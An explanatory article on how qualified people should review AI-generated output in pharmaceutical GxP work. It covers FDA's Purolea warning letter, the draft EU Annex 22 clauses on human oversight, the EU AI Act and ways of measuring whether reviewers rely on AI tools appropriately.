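# Human review of AI output in GxP work: when to rely on the tool and when to challenge it

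## GxP decisions, AI tools and the human reviewer

GxP refers to the "good practice" rules that companies must follow when they develop, make and monitor medicines; the x stands for the activity. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers making and testing the product. Good clinical practice (GCP) covers trials in people, good laboratory practice (GLP) covers the safety studies, many in animals, that come before those trials, and good pharmacovigilance practice (GVP) covers monitoring for side effects. Companies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work to draft reports, sort cases and extract data from documents. The usual safeguard is to have a person check the output before the company uses it.

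That check protects a decision, and the decisions differ between branches. Under GMP, the central decision is batch release, which determines whether a lot of, say, 40,000 vials may go to patients. Under GCP, a data manager who finds a blood pressure of "12/80" in a trial database decides whether to send the hospital a data query, a formal request to check the entry. Under GLP, a scientist decides whether one rat's strange liver value is a real finding or comes from a spoiled sample. Under GVP, a case processor decides whether an adverse event (an unwanted medical occurrence in someone who took the medicine) is serious, which broadly means that the patient died, was in danger of dying, went into hospital or suffered lasting harm. Serious cases must reach the authorities much sooner than others, so labelling one as non-serious delays a warning.

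These are all GxP decisions because each can affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* gives the trial rules two aims, protecting participants and producing credible data, and the other branches of GxP have broadly similar aims. These aims explain why so much of the work consists of records.

### The quality system around the decision

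In the United States, a drug manufacturer's quality unit has the legal authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished products, as well as every procedure or specification that bears on the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. This authority comes from *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Under *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the unit must also review and approve the production records before a batch is released.

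Those records sometimes show a deviation, which is a departure from an approved procedure or specification. For example, a filling line is allowed to stop for at most 30 minutes, and one night it stops for 52. Someone investigates, and the findings lead to corrective and preventive action (CAPA). In this case, the corrective action is to repair the line's worn stopper feed, and the preventive action is to change the maintenance schedule so that the other lines don't develop the same fault.

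Companies validate computer systems before using them in GxP work. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), the report of an international working group on drug safety, describes validation as establishing and documenting that a system consistently meets its specified requirements, from design until retirement. What the company tests depends on the tool's intended use, which is a written description of the task, inputs and conditions for which the company approves it. For example, if a model was tested only on English case reports, the company has no test results for its performance on Portuguese ones.

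The records have to satisfy the data-integrity principles known as ALCOA+. Hullings and White, in *Human in the Middle*, a conference paper from the drug developer Formation Bio, expand the acronym as attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, with the plus sign adding complete, consistent, enduring, available and traceable. AI drafts are hard to reconcile with several of these principles. On Thursday, a model can generate an account of Tuesday night that reads as though an eyewitness wrote it, and the record then has to show who vouches for each statement.

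### Classifiers, language models and their errors

People often confuse static AI models with deterministic ones. A static model no longer learns, so its parameters stay fixed during use. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A classifier that sorts images of vials into "accept" and "reject" is usually both. A large language model (LLM) typically generates text by choosing each next piece at random, weighted by probability. A company can therefore make an LLM static by locking its version and still get different drafts from the same input. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the European GMP guide, would exclude LLMs from critical manufacturing uses for this reason, though the European Medicines Agency has since been reassessing that exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

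A classifier run twice on the same vial image returns the same verdict, so if it misses a hairline crack the first time, it will miss it again. An LLM given the same notes twice can produce different drafts, so a reviewer has to read both. LLMs can also be used for classification. In *Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations*, Zou, Popko and Gaudio (2025) applied an LLM at Roche to label departures from trial protocols.

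Misclassification means assigning a case to the wrong category, such as when a safety tool marks a report "non-serious" although the doctor's letter mentions two nights in hospital. CIOMS gives missed seriousness as an example of a failure that could lead people to resume reviewing every "non-serious" case until someone has understood and fixed the cause.

Formation Bio has an LLM draft the specifications for trial data-entry forms, and its experts check the drafts against the protocol's schedule of assessments. If the protocol requires a heart tracing at week 12 and the draft has no field for it, that is an omission. Omissions leave no incorrect text for a reviewer to notice, and the consultancy Exponent (2026) rates them as harder to find than errors of content.

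Fabricated statements are usually called hallucinations. CIOMS defines a hallucination as generated content that seems authoritative but is incorrect or misleading. Exponent's definition, a statement that the underlying data don't support, fits GxP records better. If a draft deviation report states that the operator's training was up to date and nobody checked, the sentence doesn't belong in the record, even if it later turns out to be true.

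A tool can also fail while working exactly as designed if someone uses it outside its tested scope. For example, an inspection model may have learned to tell particles from bubbles in a watery solution. If the site then uses it on a thicker product, where bubbles look different, the model will still return "accept" or "reject", and the results may not look odd. Spotting the problem takes someone who knows what the company tested.

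### Review, alarms and audits

In human-in-the-loop review, a qualified person checks an AI output before it takes effect. Other definitions are looser. CIOMS adopts the European Commission's wording, "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which does not require anyone to intervene. Hullings and White reserve "in the loop" for feedback during model training and call the check at the point of use "human in the middle".

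In supervision through alarms, outputs take effect automatically and a person steps in when an alarm goes off. This is part of what CIOMS calls "human-on-the-loop", which also covers human involvement in the design. The supervisor sees only the outputs that trigger an alarm, and so misses wrong outputs that the system classifies as normal.

A periodic audit compares past outputs, either a sample or all of them, with what they should have been. An audit in June might show that a tool has mislabelled one case in fifty since March, but it would be too late to stop the March errors from taking effect.

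The volume of output often determines which of these arrangements is feasible. CIOMS describes a regulator's tool for finding duplicate reports in a safety database. By July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports, and it takes in about 8,000 new ones a day. People cannot confirm all of that output, and CIOMS reports that the tool still lacked a solid quality-assurance plan. The law firm DLA Piper takes a stricter position on manufacturing. Its *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) concludes from a US Food and Drug Administration letter that a human should review and approve every AI-generated output.

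### The five autonomy stages

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering sorts such arrangements into five stages in its *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) describes the stages and assigns several uses of AI to them.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
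| 1 | Runs in parallel to the process, with no influence on decisions | Decide as before; can collect the outputs for study | None placed here |
| 2 | Supports a decision | Make an active decision on every output | Image reading; most safety case intake |
| 3 | Carries out a step or part of one | Control and correct it | Drafting of validation documents |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself | Step in when it signals that input or output is out of range | Automated visual inspection |
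| 5 | Carries out a step, controls and corrects itself | No routine part in the step | None placed here |

In image reading, the clearest of the four, a model helps with the scan and a radiologist makes the final assessment. This is more medical practice than drug-company work, but it is a useful comparison because the human decision is easy to distinguish from the model's output.

In safety case intake, a tool extracts the patient, the drug and the event from letters, articles and trial documents. CIOMS reports a pilot that shows stage 2 in practice. A company had GPT-4 pre-fill the fields of each case. The extracted terms were highlighted in the source documents, and people checked every extraction. On average, 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in a case needed manual correction, and the estimated saving was about 20 minutes a case, or 39%. Only four professionals took part in the timing. If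 the 2.4 comes from corrections people made during the work, it excludes any errors they missed. The model's match scores also varied widely, from 60% to 100% in cases from patient support programmes, so some results were worse than the average suggests.

Stockton and colleagues think recurring types of case could move up to stage 3 or even 4 once a company has shown that extraction is reliable. CIOMS suggests starting with heavy human review, reducing it as good results accumulate, and increasing it again when performance drops.

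Automated visual inspection of injectables is at stage 4. The system checks for cracks, particles and wrong filling levels, and makes the accept-or-reject decision itself. People therefore do most of their work beforehand, when they define the defects and how they appear in images, and afterwards, when they monitor the data for changes that could reduce the model's performance.

Stages 2 and 3 seem to differ in what happens by default. At stage 3 the AI's version stands unless a person changes it, whereas stage 2 requires a person's decision before anything proceeds. This would explain why validation documents are placed at stage 3 even though people verify and refine those drafts too. On this reading, a draft that needs a signature could belong to either stage, and a company would have to look at what its reviewers actually do.

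The stage number also does not measure how high the stakes are. A misread scan at stage 2 can hurt a patient, whereas Stockton and colleagues see no direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity from drafting validation documents at stage 3.

### One deviation report, from event to approval

Deviation reports are an obvious use for AI drafting. On its blog, ISPE proposes Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant in Word and Teams, as a remedy for slow investigations, uneven writing and reports left incomplete under time pressure. In an interview with PharmTech (2026), Jaenisch estimates that it saves one to four hours per report, but warns of "work slop", low-effort output that adds more time to review than it saves in writing.

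Take an invented case. At 02:10 a filling line stops, and at 03:02 it starts again. The procedure allows 30 minutes.

The operator can make an error when entering the stop in the batch record, before anyone opens an AI tool. If he writes 02:40 instead of 02:10, the stop is recorded as 22 minutes, which is not a reportable deviation. The machine's log has the correct time, so comparing the two records reveals the error.

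An engineer gives the tool the batch record, the procedure and her notes from talking to the operator, but forgets the maintenance log, which has an entry from the week before about the same stopper feed. Or she attaches last year's version of the procedure. The draft may then accurately reflect incomplete or outdated records, and checking it against those records won't reveal the problem. A fixed list of required records would help, as would a colleague who knows which records should be included.

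The LLM's draft can contain any of the kinds of error described above. It may call the deviation minor when the site's criteria make it major. It may leave out that the operator opened the protective barrier to clear a jam. It may add that air monitoring stayed within limits, a statement that is common in such reports but that nobody has checked in this one. And if the company approved the tool only for describing events, an engineer who also asks it for the root cause is using it outside its tested scope, even if the answer looks sensible. Experts interviewed by Mayer-Negm (2025) about deviation and CAPA work would use LLMs as sparring partners for analysis and leave the decisions to people.

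The engineer's review of the draft is probably the best chance to catch an error, since she has the sources on her desk and has spoken to the operator. Checking each sentence of the draft against the sources exposes the invented air-monitoring result, but not the omission of the opened barrier. To find that, she has to start from the sources and check whether each fact appears in the draft.

The full investigation brings in people from production, maintenance and microbiology. Under the US rule in the eCFR, it must extend to other batches that the same failure may have affected, and it must end in written conclusions and follow-up. A draft that offers a tidy cause can do harm at this point, because automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence supports, may lead the team to examine only that cause. If the draft gives operator error as the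 cause, the CAPA will be retraining, and the worn stopper feed will stay on the line. The maintenance technician who remembers last week's repair can still prevent this if he is included in the investigation.

The report then goes to the quality unit, where the reviewer gets a clean document with the engineer's corrections already in it. From the report alone, the reviewer can catch a contradiction, an empty section, or a CAPA that doesn't fit the stated cause. To catch the opened barrier or the earlier repair, the reviewer has to go back to the batch record and the maintenance log. Approval closes the deviation, and the text becomes part of the file the quality unit uses to decide whether to release the batch. An error missed at this stage may be discovered only when the line jams again or an inspector asks to see the maintenance log.

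## Who answers for AI output under the GxP rules

When a quality unit approves a deviation report, the company is responsible for every statement in it, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the text. Regulators in the United States and Europe want a qualified person to review AI output, but that person's signature alone does not make the output acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the reviewer to know enough to find what is wrong or missing. The European draft rules would go further and keep some AI tools out of critical work even if a person checked every output.

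### The Purolea warning letter

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. They saw insects and filth in the plant and found that the firm released products without testing them for microbes. The owner told them she had used AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to help the firm comply with FDA's rules. The agents had produced the product specifications, the procedures and the master production records, which are the approved recipes each batch has to follow.

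FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a separate passage on these documents. According to DLA Piper, FDA had never before cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties. By the count in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, the earlier ones dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

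FDA relied on two existing rules. It told Purolea that failing to review what the AI agents wrote violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the rule that gives the quality unit its authority. The duty would have been the same if a consultant had written the documents. In the ISPE blog post *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr also interprets the letter as applying the old standard to documents written by AI.

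The other rule, 21 CFR 211.100, covers production and process controls. FDA cited it because Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. A company typically makes several full-scale batches and samples them more heavily than in routine production. When the investigators raised this, the owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

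The letter is weak evidence about how well human review works, because Purolea barely had any. Its quality unit also failed to review batch records before release, which has nothing to do with AI. FDA doesn't identify a specific error in the AI-written documents. The attorney Kalie Richardson, quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), calls them "completely inaccurate", which is a stronger claim than FDA makes in the letter. Her other observation, that nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognise that the AI was wrong, fits the letter better.

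Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA wrote to it. If it resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant and have its entire operation audited, which would provide the knowledge that the owner had expected from the software.

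Outsourcing production doesn't relieve a company of these duties either, because FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. If a contract plant uses an LLM to write its cleaning procedures, the company that owns the product remains responsible for the drug's quality. Hubmayr therefore considers a quality agreement incomplete if it doesn't mention AI. He suggests asking contractors where they use AI and how they document that a person reviewed the output before it entered the quality system.

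### Why a careful reading would have missed the validation duty

Even if the owner had read every document closely before signing it, she could have missed the need for process validation. The master production record might tell the operator to mix for 20 minutes, fill 30 ml and apply the label, and she could compare each step with the formula and find them all correct. The firm has to validate the process before it sells the product, but validation isn't a step in that record, so the draft would contain no wrong line for her to correct.

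The engineer with the deviation report could find the opened barrier by starting from the batch record. For a new manufacturing process, the reviewer has to start from the regulations, and a reviewer who doesn't know them can't check the AI output against them. Asking the same AI agent to list the requirements is a poor substitute, because it may leave out the same requirement again.

Hubmayr attributes the failure to automation bias, meaning that people scrutinize a document less when it looks complete and professional. That may well happen at companies with working quality units, but FDA describes no reviewer at Purolea whose attention slipped. Ignorance explains the case better, and a warning to distrust the AI agent would not have taught the owner what process validation is. US rules (21 CFR 211.25) already require people in drug manufacturing to have the education, training and experience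 for their tasks.

Even an honest, careful signer's signature can therefore be worthless as evidence that a document is complete. It is better evidence if the signer knows the requirements independently of the tool and has compared the draft with them.

### How much review FDA expects

Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, later made the demand more general. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his remarks, which the trade publication Inside Health Policy reported. Davis accepts AI as an aid in drafting and other GMP work, but he wants an "expert human representative" of the quality unit to clear any output before anyone acts on it. FDA will treat over-reliance as a GMP violation. Davis defines over-reliance as using AI in place of expert judgement, regulatory knowledge or quality oversight.

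The letter to Purolea calls for an "authorized" representative, while Davis calls for an expert one. A company can quickly authorise someone by adding their name to a list, but if FDA inspectors follow Davis, they may also ask what that person knows about the document's subject.

Neither statement specifies how much review is enough. Read literally, "any output" covers both a new product specification and a suggested one-word change to a cleaning procedure, but it would make little sense to spend the same effort on them. An article in the National Law Review discusses a "reasonable basis" standard, under which a company could review less as it gathered more evidence that the tool was reliable. FDA hasn't adopted such a standard. Until it explains what it would accept, quality staff have a reason to review too much rather than too little, because they may have to answer for a violation.

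Guidance could help if it covered the human reviewer's duties and the validation that FDA considers adequate. The same lawyers also imagine a voluntary programme in which FDA assesses AI tools itself, as it already does for some tools used in drug development. Companies that use the same tool would then not each have to validate it. But a general assessment of a tool couldn't show that a site had given it the right records or asked it the right question.

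### What draft Annex 22 asks of people

European regulators have tried to write down more of these conditions in advance. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted Annex 22 with PIC/S, an international body of GMP inspectorates. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025.

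The draft annex applies to AI models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only static, deterministic models in these applications. A company could use an LLM in non-critical work if qualified staff always took responsibility for checking that the output suits its intended use. FDA told Purolea that it could use AI agents for specifications and procedures if its quality unit cleared the results, whereas the draft annex would bar LLMs from critical applications even if staff cleared their output.

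For the models that remain, the PIC/S text requires people to do several jobs long before anyone signs an output. Under clause 4.2, someone with expert knowledge of the process sets the acceptance criteria, and the company approves them before testing starts. The criteria may differ between subgroups. For a model that sorts images of vials, the expert might require it to find 99% of cracks but only 90% of scratches on the outside of the glass, because a crack can let in bacteria and a scratch usually can't.

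Clause 4.3 also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the site's inspectors find 95% of cracked vials today, a model that finds 93% fails. The site therefore has to know its inspectors' detection rate first, and many sites may never have measured it. ISPE (2025), in its comments on the draft, objects that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible. This could happen if a model that estimates a powder's moisture every second replaces a laboratory test of three samples per batch. The objection is weaker where the model and the inspectors look at the same vials.

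Under clause 8.2, someone reviews which features of the input led to the model's decisions before the company approves the test results. If the cracked vials in the training images all lay on a grey tray and the good ones on a white tray, the model could score well by recognising the tray. It would then fail on the filling line, where every tray is white. A reviewer could spot this from a heat map that highlights the edges of the image, even if the accuracy figures looked excellent.

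Under clause 9.2, the company should consider having the model mark low-confidence outputs as "undecided" instead of giving a verdict. A person can then decide those cases, but a confidence threshold won't catch a wrong verdict that has a high confidence score.

### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Testing a model thoroughly can be hard, especially for rare defects. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its model misses fewer than 1% of cracked vials. Even if the model makes no mistakes in the test, the company needs about 300 cracked vials, because a model that misses 1% has about a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). With 60 cracked vials, a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 5%. If the line produces a dozen cracked vials a year, the company might prefer to test less and have a person make the final decision.

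Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 allow this, with conditions, when a model gives input to a human operator's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The company must write the operator's responsibility into the description of the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how far the company has tested the model, every output may need to be reviewed or tested.

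In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this arrangement a trade. In his experience the human half is harder, because most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. An inspector can tell from a file of 2,000 signatures that someone approved 2,000 outputs, but not whether that person would have noticed a wrong one, so the monitoring in clause 3.3 has to cover performance as well as attendance at a training course.

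The draft doesn't specify how much testing a company may skip, or how consistent the operator must be to make up for it. One site might leave a few rare subgroups out of its testing and measure its reviewers' performance every month, while another might test very little and rely on an annual training record. Both could claim to have followed clause 3.3, and an inspector would have to judge whether the second site's training record justified so little testing.

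Clause 3.3 also leaves an odd gap. It applies only where the company has cut back on testing, so a company that tests its model fully and then has an operator decide on the basis of the output has no such duty. That operator could still accept a wrong output out of habit. The drafters may have reasoned that good testing leaves fewer wrong outputs to accept, but someone still has to notice the ones that remain.

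### The dispute over reviewing every output

ISPE considers clause 10.5 too prescriptive and fears it will discourage companies from using machine learning. It prefers automated monitoring that flags anomalies to experts, who would review only where necessary. Its proposed wording would base the level of review on the criticality of the process and the testing of the model.

ISPE's position is closer to the draft than the objection suggests. Clause 10.5 already ties the level of review to criticality and testing, and uses the word "may". ISPE mainly wants to remove the suggestion that a company could end up checking everything.

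There is a good case for keeping that suggestion. Clause 10.5 applies when a company has tested the model less than it otherwise would, so the company knows less about where the model fails. Suppose a classifier wrongly rates three deviations in a hundred as minor, each time with high confidence. If the monitoring system flags only low-confidence outputs, none of the three will reach an expert, whereas someone who reads all hundred has a chance of finding them. Automated flags make more sense once tests have shown that they catch the errors that matter, but a company with such tests has less need to substitute human review for testing under clause 10.5.

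But errors can also get through when people review every output. Bhandari had a client whose tool classified deviations and proposed CAPA content, and the quality team approved each classification. A periodic review then showed that one site's deviations were always classified as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave the packaging site's deviations low scores because they lacked words such as "sterile". Some of them should have been classified as high-risk, but every classification had seemed plausible to the people who approved it.

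The error in the Pharmaceutical Online case became visible only when someone compared several months of results between sites. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not part of its training. Other clauses of the draft also ask for regular monitoring of the model's performance and of whether its inputs still fall within the intended use. The case is one consultant's account of one client, without numbers, but it shows that a systematic error can occur even when all the signatures are in place. A company that has cut its testing would need both signed reviews and monitoring of results over time.

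### Generative AI in critical uses

ISPE has a broader objection to the proposed ban on generative AI in critical work. It wants companies to be able to use LLMs and other probabilistic models in that work if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. It argues that a ban would hold back innovation, and that metrics exist for outputs that can't be assessed by simply counting right and wrong answers.

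The case for the ban starts with LLMs' lack of repeatability, which is a weak reason on its own. An LLM that rates 490 of 500 test cases correctly on Monday may get a different 490 right on Tuesday, so a single test doesn't fully describe what users will see. A deterministic model avoids this problem, but it is no safer if it repeats the same error every time. A company could also measure an LLM's variation by running each case twenty times and recording how often the answer is right. Drug manufacturers already control processes with random variation, such as the weight of tablets, and human reviewers don't always give the same answer either.

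Free text is a stronger reason. A classifier that must answer "minor" or "major" can only be wrong in a few ways, and an expert can label the right answers beforehand. A drafted investigation can leave out a fact, add one or imply a cause, and no list of correct answers covers all of this. The metrics ISPE names only partly help. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. It needs outputs that someone can mark as right or wrong. Another is coherence, or logical consistency, but an invented test result can be consistent with the rest of a report.

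The argument for an exception looks stronger for an LLM that chooses between fixed categories than for one that writes the report. The draft treats both the same because its rule is based on the type of model.

It also isn't clear which uses count as critical. ISPE points out that the draft doesn't define "direct impact", and that risk comes in degrees. It prefers a graduated scheme, such as the three levels of impact that existing international guidance uses for models. The deviation report from the filling line could be read either way. One could argue that an AI-drafted report has no direct impact on the product, since an engineer corrects it and the quality unit approves it. But the approved text becomes part of the evidence for releasing the batch, and an invented sentence in it damages data integrity. A company may use an LLM with human review under the first reading, but may not use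 one at all under the second.

### Where the annex stands

At a meeting with industry in February 2026, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on Annex 22 and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Industry associations at the meeting asked for a more flexible approach that might allow LLMs in critical applications. The regulators took no position but passed the request to the people revising the annex.

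By then the consultation had shown some support for allowing generative AI, and the drafting group sought expert advice on how that might work. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announced a workshop with an open day on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters on 1 July. Many of the questions concerned guardrails, which are technical controls that prevent, detect or contain bad output. EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails stop hallucinations and fabricated data, and what evidence would prove it. It also asked what human oversight a company still needs with guardrails in place, and whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. If so, even a good reviewer's signature can't make AI output acceptable for those decisions.

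The timetable has slipped, and publication is now due in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a meeting on 16 June. The text was still a consultation draft when Bhandari's column appeared in Pharmaceutical Online in early November 2026. A company writing its procedures now can use the clauses as an indication of what inspectors care about, but the rules on LLMs and on reviewing every output could still change.

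### Common principles and the other branches of GxP

Annex 22 covers manufacturing only. For medicines more broadly, EMA and FDA jointly published ten guiding principles of good AI practice in January 2026, which EMA has confirmed also apply to veterinary medicines. One principle calls for assessing the performance of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. A company that follows it would test its reviewers and its tool together, because the tool's accuracy alone doesn't predict which errors get past review.

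The agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 terms, due in the last quarter of 2026. A single definition can matter a great deal, as the dispute over "critical" shows.

More specific guidance for the other branches is still to come. EMA expects a mature draft of a GCP annex on computerised systems in late 2026 and a public consultation on AI in pharmacovigilance in the second quarter of 2027. A survey of regulators and companies helped set the scope of the pharmacovigilance guidance, and human oversight was the most critical topic in the early results. EMA (2026) expects guidance on AI in clinical development to follow in 2027. In June, EMA was still discussing whether its plans should cover the laboratory and animal studies that precede trials.

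None of these documents is likely to specify exactly what a reviewer should check. In February, the regulators warned industry not to expect very detailed rules, because so much depends on context. According to EMA's record, they also reminded companies that sponsors (the companies or institutions that run trials) and applicants for approval are ultimately responsible for compliance.

### The EU AI Act

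The European Union's general law on AI applies alongside the GxP rules. Article 4 of that law, on AI literacy, covers providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them at work. It applies to AI systems at every risk level. A manufacturer in the EU that buys an AI tool to draft deviation reports is a deployer and has duties under this article.

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. FDA draws a similar distinction between an authorised reviewer and an expert one, but the AI Act requires the person to be both.

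Most GxP tools probably fall outside Article 14. A system counts as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, or if it is, or is part of, certain products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III doesn't mention making or monitoring medicines, and Annex I doesn't include EU medicines law. Some systems used in or around GxP work could still be high-risk. Software that reads scans in a clinical trial may be a medical device, which Annex I covers. Annex III includes AI that evaluates employees' performance, so a company that used AI to score its own reviewers could have a high-risk system even if the tool whose output they review was not one.

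The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. An Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

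The classification may also become clearer. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission was consulting on guidelines for high-risk systems in September. At the June meeting, Commission staff agreed to work out what the Omnibus means for medicines regulation and present this to EMA's data steering group.

The Omnibus kept the AI literacy duty but relaxed it. The original Article 4 required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures that support the development of that literacy (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the amended article, they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (quoted in 9am.works, 2026).

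A general course on how language models work might therefore satisfy Article 4, but it would do little to help a company comply with the GMP rules. The relevant provisions concern the individual who signs. US law requires the person who reviews a specification to have the training and experience for that task, and clause 3.3 of the draft annex would require the company to monitor how consistently each operator performs it.

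## What appropriate reliance means

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. A company that has to monitor its reviewers' performance can't measure this just by counting the errors they find, because a reviewer who rejects every output finds all of them. Counting how often reviewers agree with the tool isn't enough either, because the tool is sometimes wrong. Asking them how much they trust the tool doesn't show what they do with its outputs.

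### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but doesn't determine. A case processor may think highly of a safety tool and still check every label because her procedure requires it. A colleague who distrusts the tool may accept all its output because sixty cases are due by five o'clock.

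In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), but accounted for only about 18% of the variation. People who often follow the advice may also follow it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

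Questionnaire scores can even be the opposite of what people's behaviour would suggest. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low noticed 18.7%. This is a single result from one experimental condition, but a site that chose reviewers for retraining by their attitudes could choose the wrong ones.

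In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting it. They blame much disuse on false alarms, which often arise because the people who set an alarm ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose one vial in 1,000 has a crack, and a camera flags 95% of cracked vials and 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 vials, it flags 95 cracked ones and 4,995 sound ones, so an inspector who checks every flag finds a crack in about one of every 54 flagged vials. If she starts ignoring flags after a week of this, she is under-relying on the camera, but retraining her won't reduce the false alarms.

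Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Calibration of a tool's own confidence scores is different, and means that outputs marked 90% confident are right about 90% of the time. Because a tool's quality can vary, Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust differs between functions and changes over time. A safety tool may extract drug names from typed letters almost perfectly but do badly with handwritten dates. A case processor who thinks it is "about 90% right" may be correct on average, but she will check the drug names too much and the dates too little. She should also reconsider that estimate after a software update.

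### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or doesn't.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a false rejection |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance: a missed error | Appropriate reliance: a detected error |

The two rows need separate figures. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that reported only the combined rate would report better oversight even though its reviewers were catching no more errors.

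Rejecting a wrong output doesn't guarantee a right result. If a tool rates a critical deviation as minor and the reviewer changes it to major, she has detected the error but the rating is still wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%, but both people can always tell when the AI is right. They rely on it equally well, yet Avery ends up with 82% correct answers and Blake with 55%. Blake scores lower because he is less accurate at the task itself, so improving how he uses the AI won't close the gap.

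When the tool drafts text, the company also has to decide what counts as a change. An engineer who replaces "commenced" with "started" hasn't rejected the draft's content. If such edits count as false rejections, a good reviewer with firm views on style will look obstructive.

### When the person judges first

A reviewer who accepts a correct rating may have weighed the tool's advice, or she may have thought the same all along. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people judge each case alone, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

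Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct judgements kept ÷ all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice

For example, an engineer might rate 100 deviations as minor or major before she sees the tool's ratings. In 15 cases she is wrong and the tool is right, and she switches to the tool's rating in 9 of them, so her RAIR is 60%. In 10 cases she is right and the tool is wrong, and she keeps her rating in 8 of them, so her RSR is 80%. Both are right in 70 of the remaining 75 cases.

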